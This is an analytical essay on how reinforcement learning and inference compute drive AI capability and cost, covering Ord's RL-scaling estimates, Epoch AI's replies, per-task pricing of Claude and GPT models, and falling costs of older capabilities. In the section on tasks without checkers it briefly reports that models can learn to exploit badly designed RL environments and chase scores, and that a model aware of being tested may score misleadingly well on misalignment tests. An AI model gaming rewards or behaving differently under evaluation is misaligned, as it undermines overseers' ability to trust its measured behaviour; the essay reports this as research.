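*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) tries to separate the direct effect of RL from the effect of longer outputs. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Ord thinks was probably its starting point. When both wrote the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from outputs about 30 times longer, which RL had enabled it to use well.

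According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), RL has let models do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's tasks. This is a qualitative gain, but it happens largely because the models can now work productively through long outputs. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the user pays for those steps each time the model does the task.

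### Models with the same loss and different scores

Pretraining loss can't reflect any of this, because developers measure it before RL begins. Kaplan relied on that fact in his December 2026 reply to OpenAI, where he compared several models' losses with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The figures below come from 机器之心, and IT之家 gives the same ones with some rounding. Losses are comparable only within one company.

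| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that a policy limiting loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

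o3 also scores higher than o1 on Epoch AI's public index, which doesn't rely on Anthropic's private benchmarks (147.1 versus 142.7, with 90% confidence intervals that don't overlap). The gap is somewhat smaller than on the AECI, but the two indexes use different scales.

The table is good evidence that ability can rise a long way on a fixed level of pretraining, but weaker evidence about the effect of RL compute itself. The reasoning models wrote far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o did, and the scores don't adjust for that. Developers also changed other things between releases, such as the examples they used for fine-tuning. The Claude models give a rough idea of how much these other changes matter. The score rose about 3 points from Claude 3.5 to 3.6, with no switch to long reasoning, and almost 8 points from 3.6 to 3.7.

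GPT-4.5 also looks better here than its reputation. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, mainly because of a larger pretraining run. That gain is about two thirds of what RL and long outputs together added on the way to o1.

### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Ord accepts that RL has worked but argues that the compute needed for further gains rises very quickly. He bases this on a chart that OpenAI published at the launch of o1. One panel plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, against the compute used for RL, and the other plotted it against the compute used for inference. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100.

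A hundred times more inference compute took the model from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more RL compute took it from roughly 33% to 66%, or about 16 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL gain per tenfold increase as half the inference gain, so going from 20% to 80% with RL would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times more RL compute.

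The rounding is fair. Taken literally, the straight lines give about 3.6 tenfold steps, or a factor of 4,000. But accuracy can't follow a straight line to 100%, and Ord treats both lines as the middle of an S-curve. On a logistic curve, the distance from 20% to 80% is 2.02 times the distance from 33% to 66%, which gives a factor of about 11,000.

More generally, on Ord's estimate a given increase in RL compute is worth the square root of that increase in inference compute. Ten times the RL is worth about three times the tokens. He checked this in three places:

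- On another version of AIME, OpenAI's training curves for o1 and o3 together cover a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, over which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%.
- o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and it reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.
- GPT-5 also reached o3's scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark with about a third of the tokens.

The last check is the weakest. Ord doesn't know how much RL went into GPT-5, and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase in RL. Any other improvement that shortened GPT-5's reasoning would have produced the same result.

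Ord also attributes the poor returns to how little information RL gives a model to learn from, which he discusses in an earlier essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. A good model has less left to learn. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code is about 1.1 bits per token. In RL, a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get it. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits. Attempts also tend to get longer as training goes on, so each verdict takes more compute. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per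 unit of compute as pretraining.

This count treats all bits as equally useful, but many of the bits in pretraining are about spacing and variable names, while the single bit in RL is about whether the whole job worked. The count explains why RL uses a lot of compute, but it can't be used to determine the slope.

### Why RL was cheap and why that would end

According to Ord, RL paid off despite these poor returns because it started from almost nothing. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training, depending on how large RL already is relative to pretraining.

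| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | After a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

Every row shows the same improvement, equivalent to using about three times as many tokens per answer. In the top row, it requires 9% more training compute, which is clearly worthwhile for a company with many users. In the bottom row, it requires nearly ten times the training compute. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

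Ord also compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Squaring that gives 1,000,000 times more RL for one GPT-sized step, which is out of reach if RL already makes up most of the cost. For Grok 4, he calculated that it would mean replacing each of 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one that held them all, and using five years of the world's electricity.

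If gains are proportional to the logarithm of each kind of compute, a company should divide its compute in proportion to the gain from a tenfold increase in each. By the same estimates, a hundredfold increase in pretraining matches a thousandfold increase in inference, so those gains are in the ratio 3 to 2, and the gain from RL is half that from inference. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord suggests a split of perhaps 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference, although he expects pretraining's share to shrink as good text runs out. By that reckoning, a company whose RL compute equals its pretraining compute is using too much of its compute for RL.

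### What Epoch AI disputes

Epoch AI replied in February 2026, accepting Ord's framing but doubting his numerical estimate, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 chart, Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points, and scaling trends are sensitive to details that outsiders can't see. Ord's November paper partly answers the first objection. It reproduces a later version of the chart with relative numbers that confirm both axes cover a factor of about 100, but the absolute amounts of compute are still secret.

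The small number of points matters a lot because the answer depends exponentially on the ratio of the two slopes. If the inference slope is $s$ times the RL slope, matching 100 times more inference takes $100^s$ times more RL. That is 1,000 times more with $s = 1.5$, 10,000 with $s = 2$, and 100,000 with $s = 2.5$. It is easy to misjudge a slope by a quarter when reading points off a published chart, and that error changes the answer by a factor of ten.

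Epoch AI also objects that the slope isn't fixed. In a study of RL scaling that it cites, one training method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks. Doubling o1's slope would bring $s$ down to 1, making RL compute worth as much as inference compute. The experiments show that o1's slope partly reflects its training method, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that the largest companies could achieve such an improvement. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute when RL was a small part of the bill, and companies have since put much of their effort into new kinds of task beyond mathematics and coding.

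Ord has good reason to say that RL with a fixed method has steeply diminishing returns, as all compute scaling does. His prediction that RL is close to its limit also assumes that RL methods will stay about as good as they were in 2025.

### Whether RL only draws out what is already there

In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Pachocki calls RL "targeted elicitation," which gives a different reason to think it is limited. GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, and OpenAI built its reasoning models to draw that ability out.

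The invented example of the model that checks its work is pure elicitation, but drawing out an ability becomes harder to distinguish from adding one when training runs for many rounds. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 29 billion attempts, so in practice it can't do it. If RL on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, the model finishes 12% of the time. No one could have used the ability before RL, even if one could say it was there all along. It is more useful to ask whether a given pretrained model limits what RL can achieve, and how far below that limit the models are.

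Through 2024 and 2025, any limit on gains from reinforcement learning was far off. o3 gained 6.5 points over o1 at practically the same loss. In 2026 the results are more mixed, judging by 机器之心's figures for the recent Claude models.

| Claude model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
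| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 (autumn) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 scored almost 5 points higher than Fable 5 on the AECI with very little change in loss, so Anthropic was still getting improvements from work after pretraining. Fable 5.2 beat the unreleased August model by 3.6 points at nearly the same loss. But the two models with the lowest loss also have the highest scores, and loss and score now improve together across the whole series, which they did not do across the three Sonnets. The AECI's error bars are wide at this level, so small gaps between neighbouring models mean little.

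OpenAI's mathematics breakthroughs came only with a better pretrained model, which supports Pachocki more directly. This evidence is suggestive at best, though, because, as thezvi objects, everything else was improving too. Epoch AI adds that the amount of reasoning a model can do in a single pass, without writing anything out, seems to be growing exponentially, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause.

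Up to December 2026, RL added a great deal to pretrained models that had stopped improving, much more than one would have guessed from the pretraining loss. The hardest new results, however, came from combining RL with better pretraining.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier RL came in. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist later split the scores by company. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from the same one-time change, large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. Many people instead attributed the second speed-up to AI agents helping to build AI. nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse. If this explanation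 is right, though, RL changed the pace of progress rather than giving a single jump, since both companies kept to roughly the new, steeper line afterwards. It would also mean that the two speed-ups are no reason to expect a third doubling.

### Tasks that no program can check

RL needs a reward, and reliable rewards are easiest to get in areas like mathematics and coding. Ord points out that RL reaches only abilities that have verifiable rewards and that companies care enough about to train. Benchmarks also need checkable answers, so their scores represent a model's other abilities less well than they did before reasoning models. Ord thinks the problems with the new approach are somewhat larger than the benchmarks show. In Kaplan's comparison, the index that puts o3 12 points above GPT-4.5 consists of the sort of task RL trains for, while users praised GPT-4.5 for its writing, which has no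 simple checker.

Companies can and do write more checkers. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each a task together with its scoring. But a model can learn to exploit a badly designed environment. Kaplan warns that a flaw in a single reward can be enough for intense training to amplify misbehaviour and a habit of chasing the score, and he connects some recent alignment incidents to broken environments. He therefore worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small pretrained models with very heavy RL. He gives some early evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. Among four recent Claude models that went through post-training at the same time, the smallest had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. The largest was also the most aware of being tested, which may have made its score misleadingly low.

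### Ord's forecast for 2027

Ord has raised his estimate of how much further RL can scale each time he has returned to the subject. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from another tenfold increase in RL compute, and then the end of cheap scaling. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. By February 2026 he saw room for about a tenfold increase before RL compute matched pretraining compute, and another tenfold beyond that, since GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford a much larger run. By his square-root rule, those two steps together would help as much as using ten times as many tokens per answer. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

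The strong results of 2026 therefore don't count against Ord's forecast, which will be hard to test even in 2027. Ord notes that a measure that ignores cost, such as METR's time horizon, could keep rising because companies spend more on inference. He also doesn't rule out a new way of using compute. More broadly, he estimates that scaling will matter perhaps half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with researchers' ideas counting for more.

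His view of pretraining has held up worst, since he thought its gains were running out just before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP also fits better with companies improving their methods than with companies using ever more compute for each gain from a fixed method. Companies are still adding RL compute, though. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, confirmed in December that the training run outside evaluators were examining was OpenAI's largest RL run yet.

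## How inference costs rise at the frontier and fall for older capabilities

The gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, which customers pay for at every use. Ord expects companies to rely on inference even more once further RL gets too expensive. Whether AI then costs more depends on which of three costs one measures, and people often confuse them.

### Price per token, tokens per task and cost per task

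Companies usually quote prices in dollars per million tokens. Output costs more than input, and input that the model has already processed (a "cache read") costs much less than new input. Cache reads matter for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, because an agent rereads the task's history at every step. Tokens per task is the number of tokens the model reads and writes to do one task. Multiplying the number of tokens of each type by its price and adding the results gives the cost per task.

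In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost more per task than its predecessor, Fable 5, despite a price cut. Anthropic had lowered the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and left its other prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average cost per task rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The price cut saved about $1.40 per task, which implies that an average task involved nearly 1.9 million tokens of cache reads. Without the cut, the average task would have cost about $5.16, or 64% more than with Fable 5.

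OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol and the same as Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But it matches Fable 5.1's score on the index at about 40% of the cost per task, or roughly $1.50, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Cost per task can differ even between one company's models with the same token prices. Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

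Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks, whether or not the model got them right. Someone who needs the job done also pays for the failed attempts and for a person to find them. For example, a hypothetical model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $5.00 per completed task, while one that costs $6 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $6.67. If a person spends $15 worth of time checking each attempt, the totals become $30.00 and $23.33, making the second model cheaper.

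### Larger tasks and diminishing returns

Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research) gives two reasons why the cost per task can rise. Models now do larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. The compute for a job may also cost more relative to what a person would charge for it. Only the second is a warning sign, because a company can raise that ratio only until the model costs as much as the person.

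Greenblatt illustrates his argument with a graph of the longest task a person or model can complete with a 50% success rate against the budget for that task, with both axes logarithmic. For people the graph is a straight line, since a job that takes twice as long costs twice as much in wages. He expects a model's curve to start roughly parallel to the human line but at much lower cost, then flatten as each further increase in task length takes a larger and larger increase in compute. He drew the curves with made-up data, not measurements.

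The table illustrates such a curve with invented numbers. A person costs $100 an hour, and the model costs 5% of that for tasks up to four hours. Beyond four hours, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the compute by eight, a rate Greenblatt mentions as plausible for work that is easy to check.

| Task length | Person | Model | Model's cost relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
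| 4 hours | $400 | $20 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $160 | 20% |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $1,280 | 80% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $10,240 | 320% |

Suppose the next model still costs 5% of a person's wage for tasks of up to 16 hours. A 16-hour task would then cost $80, four times what the old model cost for a four-hour task, but hiring a person would also cost four times as much. The developer could repeat that gain many times without pricing the model out of the market. If the next model only makes the flat part of the curve less flat, users can complete longer tasks by paying a larger fraction of a wage, and the gains stop when that fraction reaches around 100%.

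Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was the repeatable kind. He makes an exception for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thinks some of the key advances let models make good use of far more compute relative to human cost. As a test, a reader of the post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

### What METR's tasks cost

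In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord defines a model's "hourly" cost as the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a person. If this cost holds steady as horizons lengthen, models are doing more work at the same hourly cost. If it rises, part of METR's trend toward longer horizons comes from spending more per hour of work.

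METR couldn't give Ord the figures. It wants to find the best performance a model can reach at any cost, so it keeps spending until the results stop improving, and sometimes long after that. Its total spending is therefore a poor measure of how much compute the result needed. Ord instead used a chart published with METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which plots time horizon against cost for several models and for human engineers. On each curve he found the point where the model's hourly cost is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot.

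Human engineers cost at least $120 an hour on the chart. At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. They cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve levels off for good, and o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half. One o3 attempt at such a task costs about $525, and half the attempts fail, so each success costs about $1,050, compared with $180 for a human engineer at $120 an hour.

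GPT-5 illustrates the bend in the curve. It cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks (about $10 per attempt) and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks (about $240 per attempt). The longer tasks are 2.7 times as long but cost about 25 times as much, a steeper rise than the eightfold increase per doubling in the table above.

Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spots and at the points where the curves flatten. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that METR's trend is partly due to an unsustainable increase in inference compute. If so, practical use would increasingly lag behind the headline horizons.

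The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The chart has only a handful of models, and Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than those of Anthropic and xAI. METR seems to have estimated the prices of these OpenAI models based on o1, so their true costs may be several times lower, and this error would affect the $350 figure most. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which he would need to do to answer his question. The only pair of models that allows this comparison is evidence against his conclusion, since Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the same lowest hourly cost.

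Ord's numbers show that using a model at its maximum time horizon can be very expensive. They can't show whether the cheap, straight part of the curve has been getting longer, which Greenblatt's view depends on. Epoch AI adds that every model in the analysis was state of the art when it came out, so the analysis doesn't cover what the same work costs a year later.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

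The fixed-capability cost is the price over time of reaching a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If a job costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after one year and $500 to $2,000 after two.

Epoch AI's worked example uses FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched that score with about 5 million. Token use fell to about a ninth, but the total cost fell only to about a third because each GPT-5.2 token cost more. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

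Several changes lower the cost of older capabilities. Better training lets a small model match an older large one, often through distillation, in which developers train the small model to imitate the large one's reasoning. Engineers find ways to produce each token with less computation. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. New chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Developers also train models to reason in fewer words, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

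In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used what they describe as the largest dataset of the cost of running benchmarks. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Better algorithms alone accounted for about a threefold yearly gain. The researchers estimated this by looking only at open models, where competition distorts prices less, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. Meanwhile, the cost of running the frontier models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

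With Fable 5.1, the cost of running the model at maximum effort rose, while the cost of matching Fable 5's score fell. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 62 for Fable 5, and cost 20% more per task. At the next setting down, it scored 65 at $2.72 per task, 13% less than Fable 5.

The 5-to-10 figure is probably too high for ordinary users. Epoch AI acknowledges that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmarks may overstate the fall in inference costs. It also expects distillation to reach a limit, because models below a certain size are probably too small to be strong general agents.

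A later study, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), found a much slower fall. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, covering January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year, since companies seldom reprice an old model and instead sell a better one. Adjusted for capability, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Even the top of that interval is a 2.4-fold fall, half of Epoch AI's lower figure. The result also depends a lot on the benchmarks. When Zhu dropped six that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but most or all of the estimated 40% annual fall would disappear under two of the three statistical treatments. The data don't establish any fall in price per completed task.

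Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measures. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track the lowest price of reaching a given score, which a single cheap new model can bring down. Zhu's index covers what sellers charge across the models on sale, and many customers don't use the cheapest. Both could be right, since a buyer who switches models often and has work that resembles a benchmark may well see prices fall fivefold a year, while the typical buyer seems to see a much smaller drop.

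### What Anthropic charges

Anthropic's price lists show these trends in what customers pay. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The Mythos Preview price comes from *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model. The others come from *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and the product pages *Claude Opus 5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, all published by Anthropic.

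| Model | Released in 2026 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | summer | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn | $8 | $40 |

Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as the Opus model of the same month. Two months later Anthropic sold Fable 5 at 40% of the Mythos Preview price, and Fable 5.2 lowered that to 32%. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, so they may well share a pretrained model. If they do, the first price cut came from cheaper serving or a smaller margin, not a smaller model. List prices aren't enough to tell which, because they depend on what customers will pay and how much capacity the company has, as well as on its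 costs.

The Opus line shows why token prices alone are a poor guide. Opus 4 cost $15 and $75 in May 2025, while all five models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 cost $5 and $25. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* attributes the cut to growing price pressure in the market. The price then stayed the same even though the models got better and at least one of them used far more tokens per task.

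Opus 5.5 is the strongest single example of the cost of a given capability falling quickly. Anthropic says it matches Fable 5.1 on most work, and it came out about a month later at 40% of the price per token. Anthropic also estimates that it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, partly because it uses fewer tokens and cache reads fell from $0.50 to $0.20. Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task on the Intelligence Index. If that 40% saving held there, Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.40 per task, compared with $3.76 for Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on nearly every benchmark they share, but Anthropic chose the benchmarks, and this is only one pair of models from one company.

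### How fast smaller and open models catch up

If an old capability gets cheap quickly, a company that spends heavily on scaling may not stay ahead for long. The computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and again in *On the slow death of scaling*. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an essay about the later paper, she plots two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models and finds that compact models consistently beat their much larger predecessors. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

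These pairs are weaker evidence against scaling than they seem. Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 came out in 2024, Falcon 180B in 2023 and BLOOM in 2022, so each pair compares a newer small model with an older large one. The comparisons are good evidence that methods improved quickly, which is consistent with Chinchilla outperforming Gopher, but they don't show that a large model trained with 2024 methods would have been no better than the small one. Hooker makes a stronger case that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and that results on actual tasks are much less regular.

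Neil Thompson's group at MIT turned the idea into a forecast. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a frontier developer with a "meek" one that spends the same $1,000 on every training run. Better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times more effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9 times a year without any extra money. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57 times a year, so its effective compute grows about 14 times. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, the gap in loss after $t$ years is

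$$\Delta L = A\,(3.9^t C_0)^{-0.155} - A\,(14^t C_0)^{-0.155}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute that both start with and $A$ is a constant. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap opens and then closes. It is largest after a little over three years, when it equals about 24% of the reducible loss that both developers started with. It has fallen to about 10% after ten years and 4% after fifteen. With the older, smaller exponent from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, the peak comes only after about ten years.

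The same paper predicts faster convergence for people who only use models. If prices for a given ability fall ninefold a year, a fixed budget per token buys a model nine times larger each year, until it is enough for the best model on sale. The researchers found mixed evidence for this. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had closed in on the leaders on a knowledge benchmark, but when the researchers grouped models by size, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow. They also doubted that their analysis covered RL and synthetic data, which can take a model beyond predicting human text.

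Members of the same group revised the forecast in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that a small developer always catches up eventually on any measure with a maximum, such as benchmark accuracy. On a measure without a maximum, it catches up only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm). Time horizon grows much faster than that.

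The accuracy gap between two models can shrink while the gap in the length of task they can complete grows. If a long task consists of independent steps, a model with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step has a 50% chance of completing about $0.69/\epsilon$ steps in a row. At that 50% threshold, a small model that gets 1% of its steps wrong can complete about 69 steps, and a frontier model that gets 0.1% wrong can complete about 690. If both later cut their errors tenfold, the accuracy gap shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.09, but they can now complete about 690 and 6,900 steps, so the gap in steps is ten times larger.

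Which number matters depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues say that an engineer who has to check the code every few hours will eventually find a small model good enough, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible job will keep wanting the largest. They point out that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so nobody needs a bigger computer to beat people at chess.

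According to the paper, cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have often matched proprietary ones in less than a year. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months. It also found that reasoning models gained about 14 points a year on its capability index. At that pace, four months equals about 5 points, somewhat more than the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

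The price gap is much larger than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on an index of strategy and operations work, but cost $3.48 per task against $0.03. The essay *When will language models be good enough?* suggests that, for some tasks, the past year's progress at the frontier mainly lets users be lazy. It cites many reports that recent open models, with the right software around them, approach the late-2025 frontier as coding agents and run on modest consumer hardware.

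Larger models are still more capable, even among distilled models. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks of varying length. When the task was adding a list of numbers, the length at which accuracy dropped off rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest, a 14-fold increase for 47 times the parameters. The larger models didn't use noticeably fewer tokens for a given problem, and each of their tokens takes more compute. The large model is therefore worth the extra money only for sums the small one can't do. The study covers only toy problems and one family of models, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence.

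### What the leading models still do alone

Averages across many benchmarks can hide a large lead on the hardest work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On a simulated robotics benchmark that Anthropic ran, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 39.4% for the next best model in the comparison. Anthropic also says the model runs ambiguous engineering projects for days and coordinates hundreds and sometimes more than a thousand copies of itself or other models.

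Fable 5.2's lead is much smaller elsewhere. On one coding benchmark it scores 49.1% to Opus 5.5's 45.5%, at twice the price per token. It trails Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%, and is slightly behind Opus 5.5 on one of two scores for office work. The comparison excludes open models and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

None of these results is strictly a new ability, because the other models do some of the tasks too. But a customer with a freelance project that only Fable 5.2 completes can't get the same result from a cheaper model, unless the cheaper model occasionally succeeds and the customer can tell when it has. The leads also don't last long. At the start of September, Fable 5.1 was the best model Artificial Analysis had measured. It scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, below Opus 5.5, which costs less than half as much per token.

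### Rationing the expensive models

A company that pays by the token has good reason to ration the best models. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work and reserving Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical problems. It also charges half price for work submitted in batches.

Customers can also limit how long a model reasons. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings. From the lowest to the highest, its output on the Intelligence Index grew 11-fold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, while its score rose from 58 to 66. The last step up in effort raised the score from 65 to 66 and added $1.04 per task. A company running 100,000 such tasks a month would pay an extra $104,000 a month for that one point, which would make sense only if the gain came on tasks where mistakes are expensive.

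Sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it saves far more. At the prices The Decoder reports, 100,000 strategy and operations tasks would cost $348,000 with Fable 5 and $3,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sending a tenth of them to Fable 5 and the rest to DeepSeek would cost about $37,500. But the company has to know which tasks need Fable 5, and if employees have to check every answer to find out, their time could easily cost more than the company saves on tokens.

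A company's cap on employees' AI use is weak evidence that the newest models aren't worth the money. When each use costs money, employees spend the budget faster on a tool they find useful, so a cap can also mean that they found more uses for the models than the company had planned for. Which model they are still allowed to use is better evidence. If work moves from Fable to Opus and nobody notices a difference, the extra ability had little value for that work, even if Fable is the only model that can do somebody else's.

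## How far Claude Mythos Preview departed from earlier models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use the new model, for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. According to leaked information, the model belonged to a new tier above Opus.

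Most of the evidence about Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic because so few people could try the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. It also details small gains and some embarrassing mistakes, which makes it a better source than most launch material.

### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic's evidence that Mythos Preview broke above trend is its slope-ratio test, which compares the pace of progress on the AECI before and after a chosen breakpoint. Anthropic took each Claude model at its best settings, kept only the models that beat every earlier one, and ran the test with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it, depending on which model was used.

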